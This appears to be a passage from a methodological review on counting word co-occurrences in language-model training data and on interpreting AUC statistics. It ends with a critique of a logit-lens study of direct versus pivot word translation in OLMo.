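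Elasticsearch is also still used. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index of FineWeb, a large web corpus, organised by language. The index returns the number of matches and the text around each one. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) applies Elasticsearch to language-model training data and explains how it can store text both in a normalised form and exactly as written.

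Open training data has also grown. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists public datasets for Olmo 3.1, including a 5.5-trillion-token version of Dolma 3. Infini-gram's public service includes the 4.6-trillion-token training data of the earlier OLMo 2 but does not list Dolma 3. Researchers can build their own index of Dolma 3 with the code that Liu and colleagues released.

### Documents, training sequences and windows

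The unit of text determines which appearances count as joint ones.

| Unit | What it lets in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Translations anywhere on the page, but also unrelated mentions thousands of words apart | Translations on a separate page |
| Training sequence | Everything the model processed together, including unrelated documents that happen to share a sequence | Translations that fall into the next sequence |
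| Window of 1,000 tokens | Most translations that follow a paragraph or short article | Translations that follow a long text |
| Window of 150 characters | Menus, dictionary entries and translations in brackets | Most translations that follow a full paragraph |

Counting within training sequences best matches direct learning, which requires both words to be in the same sequence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, wrote a program that does this. It searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms in about a day, using 900 processors. Counting this way requires knowing how the developers divided the text for training. That information is public for OLMo, but Merullo and colleagues did not have it for GPT-J, an older open model, so they used WIMBD's document counts instead.

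They also compared the two methods on OLMo's data and found a correlation of 0.99 between the counts. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94, meaning that counts within sequences were generally a little lower than document counts. A uniform difference of this size would not affect a study that only ranks pairs, for example by using AUC (the probability that a random item from one group has a higher count than a random item from another).

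Merullo and colleagues counted related names and terms, such as a country and its capital, which writers often mention in the same sentence. A bilingual document may give the whole English text before the Chinese, so "beef" and 牛肉 can be thousands of tokens apart. The two counting methods may therefore disagree more for translations than for related terms.

Very long documents cause the largest errors. Elazar and colleagues found an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens in both the Pile and RedPajama, two public training corpora. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, a model would process it in more than 13,000 pieces. A document count treats any two words in the encyclopedia as co-occurring, even if one is in the first volume and the other in the last.

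A short window avoids this problem but can miss useful text, such as the bilingual thesis abstracts in the corpus of Shao and colleagues. These are usually long enough that a word and its translation are more than 150 characters apart. The number of words in a window also depends on the language. A 150-character window holds about 25 English words but far more Chinese words, most of which have only one or two characters.

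#### Counting in parallel text

Restricting the search to parallel text would remove many accidental matches, but it would not settle how to count the rest. *Models of Co-occurrence* (Melamed, 1998) shows how counting can go wrong even in passages already matched with their translations. If "beef" appears three times in an English passage and 牛肉 three times in the Chinese one, many published methods would have multiplied the two numbers and counted nine co-occurrences. But each "beef" most likely corresponds to one 牛肉, so the right count is three.

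Melamed suggests counting joint appearances as either the smaller or the larger of the two words' counts in the passage. The smaller is right if each word has at most one translation in the passage, and the larger if each has at least one. If "beef" appears three times and 牛肉 twice, perhaps because the translator used a pronoun once, the smaller count gives two joint appearances, the larger gives three, and multiplying the counts gives six.

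Counting within a distance instead of a passage raises another problem, because one occurrence of a word can be close to several others. If a text contains "beef" twice and 牛肉 twice, the first "beef" might be close only to the first 牛肉, while the second "beef" is close to both. That makes three close pairs but at most two translations, since each occurrence can belong to only one translation pair. Melamed therefore counts the largest number of close pairs that can be formed without using any occurrence twice.

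Document counts avoid multiplication because each document adds at most one. The drawback is that a bilingual cookbook with 200 recipes for beef adds no more than a page that mentions beef once.

### Matching the right words

A search program matches strings of characters, which may not be the words the researcher had in mind.

If a word is spelled the same in both languages, a search for documents with both words returns every document that contains that spelling. For example, "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. He et al. left such pairs out of their counts. When Körner et al. related counts to learning, they excluded any pair for which copying the source word would be a correct answer.

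A translation can also be spelled like an unrelated word in the source language. The French for "bread" is "pain", so a search for both words also finds English articles about gluten and stomach pain. In a mostly English corpus such as Dolma, these articles could easily outnumber the bilingual ones. One remedy is to count only documents in which a language-detection program finds some French. Another is to read a sample of the matching documents and adjust the count. If 5 out of 100 sampled documents contain the French word, a count of 40,000 should be reduced to about 2,000.

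Counting only dictionary forms misses many appearances of inflected words. For example, a search for the German "tanzen" (to dance) misses "tanzt" and "getanzt". The undercount is larger in languages whose words have many forms, which makes counts hard to compare across language pairs.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) used infini-gram in *Counting Clues* to count how often diseases and symptoms appear together. They searched for each term with and without a capital letter and with and without a space in front, because each version can produce different tokens. Adding the joint counts for different forms would count a document more than once if it contains more than one form. If 300 documents contain "dance" and "tanzen" and 200 contain "dance" and "Tanz", the number of documents with at least one of these pairs is 500 minus the number that contain all three words.

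Many words also have several valid translations. A researcher who counts only the one in the answer key may conclude that a model was rarely trained on a word alongside its translation, when the word often appeared with a synonym of that translation. Körner and colleagues searched for every translation listed for a word and used the highest count. Adding the counts would have favoured words with longer lists, and the lists varied in length partly because some were incomplete. Using the highest count avoids that bias but ignores whatever the model learned from the other translations.

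#### Chinese and Japanese

Körner and colleagues matched whole words in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so "ala" would not match part of "Alabama". This method does not work for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. A search for 马, the Chinese for "horse", also finds 马上 (immediately) and 马来西亚 (Malaysia). A search for 京都 (Kyoto) in Japanese finds 東京都, the official name of Tokyo.

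A program can divide the text into words before searching, but it will make some mistakes. Searching by tokens can also cause errors, because tokens often differ from words. Infini-gram finds only matches that fit its token boundaries, so it can miss a word if the surrounding characters change how the text is divided. Infini-gram mini searches by character and finds every occurrence of the string, including those inside longer words. Counts are more reliable for longer words than for single characters, though even 牛肉 (beef) appears inside the word for beef noodles.

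#### Duplicated documents

Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. In the Pile the figure was more than 60%, largely because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. If a website has copied the same bilingual menu 500 times, that single text adds 500 to the number of documents containing both "beef" and 牛肉.

A corpus may contain 500 copies of one menu that includes both a word and its translation. Whether to count every copy depends on what the model was trained on. If the developers left the copies in, the model was trained on the pair 500 times, and the count should reflect that. But 500 copies of one menu probably teach a model less than 500 different texts would, since it can learn to continue that particular menu. If the developers removed duplicates before training, counting in the original corpus overstates how often the model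 was trained on the pair. Reporting the count both with and without duplicates would show how much the result depends on them.

### Raw counts and PMI

Common words often appear together by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed joint count with the count expected if the two words were independent. The expected count is the product of the two marginal frequencies divided by the number of documents, N:

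PMI = log₂(joint count × N ÷ (frequency of word 1 × frequency of word 2))

With a base-2 logarithm, PMI is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance.

The table compares three invented pairs in a corpus of one billion documents. Both words in a pair have the same marginal frequency.

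| Pair | Frequency of each word | Joint documents | Expected by chance | PMI in bits | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 775 |
| B | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1,184 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.000000001 | 29.9 | 43 |

For pair A, the expected count is a million times a million divided by a billion, or 1,000. The observed count is twice that, so the PMI is 1 bit. The words in pair B appear together in only 100 documents, but that is 1,000 times the expected count, so the PMI is about 10 bits. PMI therefore ranks B above A, even though A has the higher raw count.

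The raw count is a better measure of how many opportunities a model trained on this corpus had to learn each pair, and the words in pair A occur together more often. But chance alone would produce half of those co-occurrences, and many may come from long documents that contain no translations. PMI is a better measure of how closely the words are associated. A word from pair B is a better predictor of its partner, which appears in 1% of the documents containing that word, compared with 0.2% for pair A.

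Pair C shows the main weakness of PMI. Its words each appear only once in the corpus, in the same document, yet its PMI is by far the highest. A misspelt name beside an unusual product code could get this score. If the words had appeared in separate documents, the PMI would be the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Researchers can reduce the problem by excluding pairs below a minimum count or by adding a small number to every count. However, a minimum count would exclude pairs that seldom appear together, which a test for shortcuts needs.

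The log-likelihood ratio accounts for the amount of evidence. It compares the observed and expected numbers of documents in four groups: those with both words, those with only the source word, those with only the translation, and those with neither. For each group, one multiplies the observed number by the natural logarithm of observed divided by expected. The ratio is twice the sum of the four results. It ranks B first, A second and C far behind.

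A high ratio is strong evidence that an association exists, but the association itself may be weak. If the corpus and all the counts double, the ratio doubles, while PMI stays the same. The ratio can also mislead at very low counts. Pair C's score of 43 is well above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, although it is based on one document. Duplicates make this worse, because the calculation treats each copy as independent evidence.

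Both measures have a further problem with translations. Most documents are in one language, so an English word and a Chinese word will usually appear together less often than independence predicts, whatever they mean. A translation pair with a PMI of zero may therefore be more closely linked than most English–Chinese pairs. Randomly chosen English–Chinese pairs with similar word frequencies would be a fairer baseline.

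### When the training data is secret

Researchers cannot get any of these counts directly for a model whose developers keep its training data secret. They commonly use a proxy corpus instead, a public collection that resembles the secret one. Jia and colleagues used RedPajama to study LLaMA because RedPajama's creators had followed the published description of LLaMA's training data.

A proxy is likely to be reliable for common English words, which have similar frequencies in most large collections of web text. Joint counts across languages are riskier because they depend on a small share of bilingual pages, which developers may filter differently even if they start from the same web crawl. Checking whether pairs rank in the same order across several public corpora would give some idea of the error, though all of them might differ from the secret corpus in the same way.

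Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate frequencies from the model itself. For each relation, such as the one between singers and their bands, they looked for a single linear formula that converts the model's internal representation of a singer, such as John Lennon, into the representation from which it produces the band's name. In OLMo-7B, such formulas worked better for relations whose terms appeared together more often in the training data (a correlation of 0.82), so how well a formula works is a clue to that frequency.

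They trained a statistical model to predict frequencies from these clues, using one language model whose data they could search, then tested it on another language model. The table gives the share of estimates between a tenth and ten times the true count.

| What they estimated | Language model tested | Using internal representations | Using answer probabilities and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
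|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of one term | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Frequency of one term | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Joint count of two terms | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Joint count of two terms | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The percentages for joint counts are higher, but mostly because those counts varied less, so the average was a good guess. On OLMo-7B, the method beat that guess by only one percentage point. Merullo and colleagues conclude that joint counts are probably too hard to predict from these clues.

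Individual estimates can also be far off. The name "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The method estimated 5,826 occurrences when it started from her son Prince William, and 131 when it started from her son Prince Harry.

Even a successful estimate is too coarse for many comparisons, since a true count of 100 could be estimated as anything from 10 to 1,000. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's service. Merullo and colleagues tested it on facts, not translations. Models with public training data are still a much better choice for studying co-occurrence shortcuts.

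## How an AUC summarises co-occurrence and what it can hide

Researchers can use the co-occurrence count of every pair in a test to compare two groups of items, such as the words a model translated correctly and those it got wrong. The AUC summarises whether one group tends to have higher counts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item from that group has a higher count than a randomly chosen item from the other, with ties counted as half.

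AUC stands for "area under the curve". For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers with co-occurrence counts above it against the share of wrong answers with counts above it. Radiologists judge diagnostic tests the same way, with diseased and healthy patients as the two groups. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area equals the probability of ranking a random diseased patient above a random healthy one.

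### Calculating an AUC from ranks

Suppose a model translates three words correctly, with co-occurrence counts of 900, 400 and 30, and three words wrongly, with counts of 500, 20 and 5. The AUC calculation starts by ranking all six counts from lowest to highest.

| Count | 5 | 20 | 30 | 400 | 500 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Answer | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

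The formula is:

AUC = (R − n(n + 1)/2) ÷ (n × m)

The AUC is (R − n(n + 1)/2) / (nm), where R is the sum of the right answers' ranks, n is the number of right answers and m is the number of wrong ones. If there are three wrong answers and the three right ones rank 3, 4 and 6, then R is 13. Subtracting 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 leaves 7, and dividing by 3 × 3 gives an AUC of 0.78.

Comparing the nine pairs directly gives the same result. Of the counts for right answers, 900 is higher than all three counts for wrong answers, while 400 and 30 are each higher than 20 and 5 but lower than 500. The right answer therefore has the higher count in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs.

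The subtraction removes comparisons among the right answers. An item's rank is the number of items with counts no higher than its own, so a right answer's rank includes itself and any right answers below it. With three right answers, these always add 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the sum of the ranks. The remaining 7 is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC. Ranking is much faster than comparing every pair in a large test, since two groups of 1,000 items form a million pairs.

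An AUC of 1 means every right answer has a higher count than every wrong one, and 0.5 means neither group tends to have higher counts. Below 0.5, the wrong answers tend to have higher counts. Swapping the groups in the example would turn 0.78 into 0.22, so readers can interpret a published AUC only if they know which group's ranks went into the sum. Some researchers instead use Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) gives the AUC as (D + 1)/2.

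Tied counts share the average of the ranks they occupy. If the right answer with a count of 30 had a count of 20 instead, it would tie with a wrong answer for ranks 2 and 3, and both would get 2.5. The AUC would fall to (12.5 − 6)/9, or 0.72. Ties matter for translation because many pairs may have a count of zero, especially when both languages are scarce in the corpus. If 40% of the items in each group had a count of zero, 16% of all comparisons would be ties. If a program ranked tied items by their position in a file, and all the right answers were listed last, it would treat those ties as wins and raise the AUC by 0.08.

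The AUC depends only on the order of the counts, so taking their logarithms doesn't change it (after adding one to every count, because zero has no logarithm). Changing 900 to 9 million wouldn't change it either. PMI can put the pairs in a different order, so its AUC may differ from that of the raw counts.

### Which groups the counts separate

An AUC bears directly on a benchmark score only if the two groups it compares are right and wrong answers. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) compared these groups in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They asked RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models with public training data, general-knowledge questions and counted how often short token sequences from each question appeared in that data. The AUC was about 0.6, so questions with more common wording were somewhat more likely to get a correct answer. When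 the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the question counts had no measurable relationship with correctness.

These counts measure how often the question's wording appears, so they provide little information about its co-occurrence with the answer. They are still relevant to the model's accuracy, which is what a benchmark measures.

He and colleagues apply the same formula to a different pair of groups, items with direct behaviour and items with pivot behaviour, where the model goes through a related third word. Their AUC would be the same whether the model had translated every item correctly or every item wrongly. Connecting it with a benchmark score also requires the model's accuracy in each group.

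When an AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, marking errors can put answers in the wrong group. For example, an answer key that rejects "woman" for the French "femme" puts a good translation among the wrong answers. If such errors are unrelated to the co-occurrence counts, they make the two groups' counts more alike and pull the AUC towards 0.5.

An AUC can also hide a relationship that changes direction. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model's answer was a very common phrase in the training data, it was often wrong. Below a certain frequency, more of the answers were genuine names, and accuracy rose with frequency. A single AUC combines these two trends, which partly cancel out.

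Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated an extreme case in which two groups of 1,000 values came from bell curves with the same centre, but one curve was 30 times as wide as the other. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average AUC was 0.50. The AUC would also be 0.5 if every right answer had a count near 100, while half the wrong answers had counts near 5 and the other half near 5,000, even though the counts would separate the groups perfectly. A plot of accuracy against count would show the separation.

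### When word frequency produces the result

Pairs of common words tend to appear together more often than pairs of rare words, and models also tend to learn common words better. An AUC above 0.5 may therefore reflect how well the model has learned each word on its own. The following invented test has twenty items, divided into two bands by marginal frequency.

| Words | Co-occurrence count of each pair | Right | Wrong | AUC |
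|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Rare | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 or 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |

Within each band, every comparison is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. Pooling the bands gives 100 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. In 64 of them, the right answer is from the frequent band and the wrong one is from the rare band, so the right answer has the higher count. In 4, the bands are reversed and the right answer has the lower count. The other 32 are ties, and each counts as half. The pooled AUC is therefore (64 + 16)/100, or 0.80.

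Co-occurrence may still have an effect in this example. The model may do better on the frequent band because it has learned the individual words better, because it has processed the pairs together more often, or both. Both explanations fit the results, since every frequent word also has a high co-occurrence count. The AUC of 0.5 within each band can't distinguish between them, because the counts within a band are identical and so could never separate right answers from wrong ones. Distinguishing between them would require a test in which frequency and co-occurrence vary separately.

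A medical study shows how much pooling can affect an AUC. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect breast cancer. Its AUC was 0.838 on American exams, 0.892 on British ones and 0.945 on the two sets combined. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British exams but only 0.9% of the American ones, and the model gave British exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer. In about 77% of the combined set's comparisons between a cancer and a healthy case, the cancer was British and the healthy case was American, so recognising the country was enough to get many of them right. After the team trained the model on equal numbers of cancers from each country, the combined AUC fell to 0.920, although both separate AUCs rose.

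Pooling can also make an AUC too low. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) write in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* that this happens when a third factor shifts the measurement but not the outcome. In word translation, that factor could be the language pair. Suppose a model gets one English–French word right and one wrong, with co-occurrence counts of 2,000 and 1,000, and one Japanese–French word right and one wrong, with counts of 20 and 10. The AUC is 1 for each language pair but 0.75 when they are pooled, because the right Japanese–French answer has a lower count than the wrong English–French one. A single AUC for many language pairs can therefore be misleading even if the model is equally accurate on all of them.

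### Adjusting for frequency

One remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only within the same frequency band and average the resulting AUCs. Janes and colleagues describe a method that weights each band by its number of cases, here the right answers. An AUC of 0.70 in a band with 300 right answers and 0.50 in a band with 100 would give a weighted average of 0.65. This average is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher co-occurrence count than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same band.

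The frequency bands have to be narrow, or frequency will still vary within them. They also have to cover both words, since a common English word can have a rare translation. Five bands for each word make 25 combinations, so a list of 2,000 items leaves an average of only 80 in each. If a strong model makes no mistakes in the combination with the most frequent words, that combination has no AUC, because calculating one requires both right and wrong answers.

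Regression uses all the items at once. A logistic regression for this purpose could take the form:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × log(joint count + 1) + c × log(source frequency) + d × log(translation frequency)

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The coefficient b measures how the odds change with the joint count when both marginal frequencies stay the same. If b is 0.3, doubling (joint count + 1) multiplies the odds by 2 to the power 0.3, or 1.23. A word with a 50% chance of being right would then have a 55% chance. Taking logarithms matters here because regression uses the size of the counts as well as their order.

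Regression assumes that the log-odds are linear in each logarithm, which may be false for very rare or very common words. If joint counts closely follow marginal frequencies, many combinations of b, c and d fit the data almost equally well. The estimate of b will then be too imprecise to be much use, even if the estimated effect is large.

An AUC calculated from the regression's predictions is not an adjusted AUC. *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature*, a study of a test for tuberculosis risk, explains the difference. A score that combines a test with other information about the patients can do well even if the test is poor, because the other information may predict the outcome. Likewise, predictions based on both co-occurrence and marginal frequency could have a high AUC even if co-occurrence contributes nothing. Measuring what co-occurrence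 adds requires comparing these predictions with ones based on marginal frequency alone.

### How precise an AUC is

Even if counts were unrelated to the groups, an AUC from a limited number of words would rarely be exactly 0.5. The standard error measures how much it typically varies by chance. If both groups have the same distribution of counts and there are no ties, the standard error is:

√((n + m + 1) ÷ (12 × n × m))

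With 1,000 items in each group, the standard error of the AUC under chance is √(2,001 / 12,000,000), or about 0.013. About 95% of chance results fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5.

| Items in each group | Standard error | Range of 95% of chance results |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 1,900 and 100 | 0.030 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 1,990 and 10 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |

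The reliability of an AUC depends most on the size of the smaller group. If a model gets only ten words wrong in a test of 2,000, an AUC of 0.65 could easily arise by chance. Readers therefore need to know the size of each group, not just the total.

The formula also understates the error if one group is much more widely spread than the other. In Grendár's simulation of such a case, the AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.016 instead of 0.013.

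When the AUC, A, is not 0.5, Hanley and McNeil use a longer formula:

√((A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) ÷ (n × m))

In a word test, Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both have higher counts than one random wrong answer. Q₂ is the probability that one random right answer has a higher count than each of two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A), where A is the AUC. For an AUC of 0.65 with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, these give a standard error of about 0.012 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.67. With 100 of each, the interval is 0.57 to 0.73.

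Both formulas assume that the items are independent, which is unlikely when researchers translate one word list into several languages. If "beef" is an easy word, it may be easy in French, Chinese and Japanese, so pooling the results for 2,000 words in three languages gives less information than 6,000 unrelated items would. Janes and colleagues faced the same problem with hearing tests on newborns, because many babies had both ears tested. They used the bootstrap, which draws a random sample from the original data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUC, typically a thousand times or more. They sampled by baby instead of by ear, keeping each baby's results together. The equivalent for a word test is to sample by English word, keeping all its translations together.

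A narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance in which words were tested. It doesn't account for false matches in the corpus search or the influence of word frequency, and testing more words would not remove either.

### What an AUC of 0.65 means

An AUC of 0.65 for right and wrong answers means that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher count than a randomly chosen wrong one 65% of the time. It doesn't mean that counts correctly predict whether the model is right 65% of the time. To predict answers one at a time, a researcher must choose a cut-off and guess that the model gets every word with a count above it right. Suppose the groups are equally large and the logarithms of their counts form bell curves of the same width. The centres of the curves are then about half a standard deviation apart, and the best cut-off predicts about 61% of answers correctly, compared with 50%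 for random guessing.

Co-occurrence can explain far less than 65% of the variation in the model's answers when the AUC is 0.65. Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant $R^2$ via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, relate AUC to explained variance by assuming that a yes-or-no outcome comes from a hidden continuous scale. For word translation, this scale could be how strongly the model links the two words in each pair, with a right answer whenever the link exceeds some threshold. Explained variance is the square of the correlation between the counts and that hidden scale. If half the answers are right, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, so the counts explain roughly a tenth of the variance.

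The same AUC can correspond to different amounts of explained variance, depending on what share of the answers are right. In Dey and Zipunnikov's calculations, an AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 (36% of variance explained) if the two groups are the same size, but only 0.4 (16%) if the group of interest makes up 1% of the items.

The AUC also doesn't measure how much a benchmark score depends on pairs with high co-occurrence counts. The two invented models below each translate 1,000 words that share one high count and 1,000 that share one low count. They have the same AUC, but one has a much larger gap in accuracy between the two sets than the other.

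| Model | Right, high counts | Right, low counts | Overall score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 650 | 350 | 50.0% | 0.65 |
| B | 980 | 930 | 95.5% | 0.65 |

Model A's score would fall by 15 percentage points if the test contained only low-count words, and model B's by 2.5. The two models have the same AUC because it compares right answers with wrong ones, however many there are of each. Model B makes only 90 mistakes, but 70 of them are on low-count words. To estimate how much a score would change with different test words, researchers need the accuracy at each level of co-occurrence.

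Even those accuracies would not prove that co-occurrence caused the difference. Words that often appear beside their translations may also be more concrete or less ambiguous, and some may be easier because the model can copy part of the spelling. A high count may also mean that the corpus contains a lot of text in both languages on the same subject, from which the model could learn what each word means. Researchers can adjust for these factors only if they have measured them. A more direct test is to train otherwise identical models with and without certain pairs appearing together, much as Shao and colleagues did with whole bilingual documents.

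## The study that linked co-occurrence to two patterns inside the model

He and colleagues propose that a language model translates single words in two ways. It tends to go straight from a word to its translation if the two often appear together in the training text, and through a related third word if they seldom do. To test this, the team examined how OLMo processed words in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, and compared the results with co-occurrence counts from its training data. They found a weak link for language pairs that include English and little or none for the others. They did not compare the counts with the model's accuracy.

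### Reading a model's intermediate layers

OLMo-7B processes text through 32 layers in sequence. After each layer, the model's state at a given position in the text is a list of about 4,000 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score, or logit. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

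The logit lens applies this final step to the states from earlier layers. It produces a set of probabilities for each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. He and colleagues applied it where the model is about to produce the first token of the translation.

A word the lens shows in a middle layer may play no part in the answer. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability tools for non-experts, the lens shows what information is present in a state, not what the model uses. The model may also rely on information that never becomes the top token.

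The lens has other known weaknesses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM, and introduces the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and still found that early layers mostly produce generic guesses. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in English text more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. The model had replaced almost 80% of these early guesses by the last layer.

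### Direct and pivot behaviour

He and colleagues look only at the token with the highest probability across all layers, to avoid reading too much into a word that appears by chance. They illustrate the two patterns with English-to-Chinese translations. For "biology", the lens shows the English word and then its Chinese equivalent, with no other prominent word between them. For "bronchitis", the most probable token across all layers is "lung", which appears before the Chinese word.

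They classify an item as showing direct behaviour if the most probable token belongs to the input or the output, and as showing pivot behaviour otherwise.

Right and wrong answers can occur with either pattern. The two wrong answers in this table are invented.

| Pattern | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "biology" becomes 生物学 | "biology" stays "biology" |
| Pivot | "bronchitis" becomes 支气管炎 by way of "lung" | "bronchitis" becomes 肺炎 (pneumonia) by way of "lung" |

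Weak models often copy the source word instead of translating it. In the model that Körner and colleagues trained, copies of either the source word or one of the solved examples reached 56.3% of outputs early in training. OLMo-7B has had far more training and presumably copies less, but whenever it confidently copies the source word, the rule counts the item as direct.

Neither pattern exactly matches a co-occurrence shortcut. If a model works out what "biology" means and then finds the Chinese word, the lens may show "biology" in the middle layers because that is the English name for the concept. Under the rule, this would count as direct behaviour even though the model translated through meaning. Passing through "lung" might reflect knowledge of what bronchitis is, or only a loose association between words that appear in medical texts.

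### The co-occurrence counts and the AUC

For each translation direction, He and colleagues calculated an AUC comparing the co-occurrence counts of direct and pivot items. They used their WIMBD counts of Dolma documents and left out pairs with identical spelling, such as 牛肉, which means "beef" in both Chinese and Japanese.

| Source language | To English | To French | To Chinese | To Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
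| English | – | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| French | 0.63 | – | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.54 | – | 0.49 |
| Japanese | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

A value above 0.5 means that direct items tend to have higher counts. The paper's notation is easy to misread because it uses P, a common label for the positive group, for the items with pivot behaviour. But the formula sums the ranks of the direct items, which the text calls the positive examples.

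The six values for pairs with English average 0.63, and the other six average 0.53, so direct behaviour is somewhat more common among English pairs that often appear together. Even the highest value, 0.65, is modest. If the two groups were the same size, the counts would explain about a tenth of the variation in behaviour.

He and colleagues don't report how many items fell into each group, so it is hard to say how much of this could be chance. If the 2,000 words in their dataset split evenly, chance alone would usually give a value between 0.47 and 0.53, and all six English values would be well outside that range. With 1,900 words in one group and 100 in the other, the range would be wider. The six English values would still be outside it, but the only other value outside it would be the 0.58 for French to Chinese.

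The count for a pair is the same in both directions, since the same documents contain both words. The difference between 0.58 for French to Chinese and 0.54 for Chinese to French must therefore come from how the rule classified the items. The model may process the two directions differently, or the classification may be noisy.

He and colleagues attribute the two behaviours to co-occurrence frequency. This is a causal claim, but the AUC shows only that the behaviours and co-occurrence frequency are related.

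### Other explanations for the link

The alternative explanations below are inferences from the paper's method and numbers, not experimental findings. The only related point He and colleagues make is that counts separate the patterns poorly outside English.

#### Confidence in the answer

The classification rule may partly measure how confident the model is. A model that is sure of its answer gives it a probability close to 100% in the last layers, and no word from a middle layer can exceed that. The rule then classifies the item as direct, even if the model passed through a third word on the way. Suppose a model translates two words by the same process, and the lens gives these probabilities:

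| Pair | Highest probability of a third word | Highest probability of the answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often appears together | 45% | 90% | Direct |
| Seldom appears together | 45% | 30% | Pivot |

Confidence tends to rise with frequency, because each training step on a pair makes its translation more probable. Pairs with high counts would therefore be more likely to fall in the direct group even if the model processed every word the same way.

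The strength of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. The paper's diagrams show 31 layers, so the team may have left out the last one, although a confident answer often becomes highly probable a few layers before the end. The phrase "highest probability across all layers" could also mean a total over the layers instead of a single peak, which would give a late answer less of an advantage. Comparing only items answered with equal confidence would show whether co-occurrence still matters.

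#### Word frequency

He and colleagues did not control for marginal frequency. "Biology" is probably much more common than "bronchitis", and the same is likely true of their Chinese equivalents. OLMo's training data therefore probably contained more examples of the words for biology in each language separately, as well as more examples of the two together. Either could lead to direct behaviour, so the comparison should adjust for the frequency of both words.

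#### Meanings without a name

The logit lens can identify a concept only if the vocabulary has a token for it. It can also miss a concept when the model splits probability among several related tokens. For example, "lung", "lungs" and "pulmonary" might each have a probability of 15% while the source word has 20%. The rule would classify the item as direct, although the three related words total 45%.

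To reduce false matches, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms and applies a threshold of 0.1. He et al. use only the top token.

A lens's top token can change even when the model's state does not. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026; a different He) examined lenses that learn their correction from a text sample. It applied one lens trained on English and another trained on Chinese to identical states in the model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses trained on different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. Yet at one layer the same underlying feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens in up to 78% of cases. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it does not learn from a text sample, but the result is a reason for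 caution about any rule that depends on which of several related tokens comes first.

#### English in the middle layers

Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that Llama-2 models use English internally when they work in other languages. If OLMo does this too, the rule classifies the same process differently depending on the language pair. When the model translates the French "bœuf" into Chinese, "beef" is neither the input nor the correct translation, so a high probability for "beef" counts as pivot behaviour. When the model translates "beef" from English, the same high probability counts as direct behaviour because "beef" is the input.

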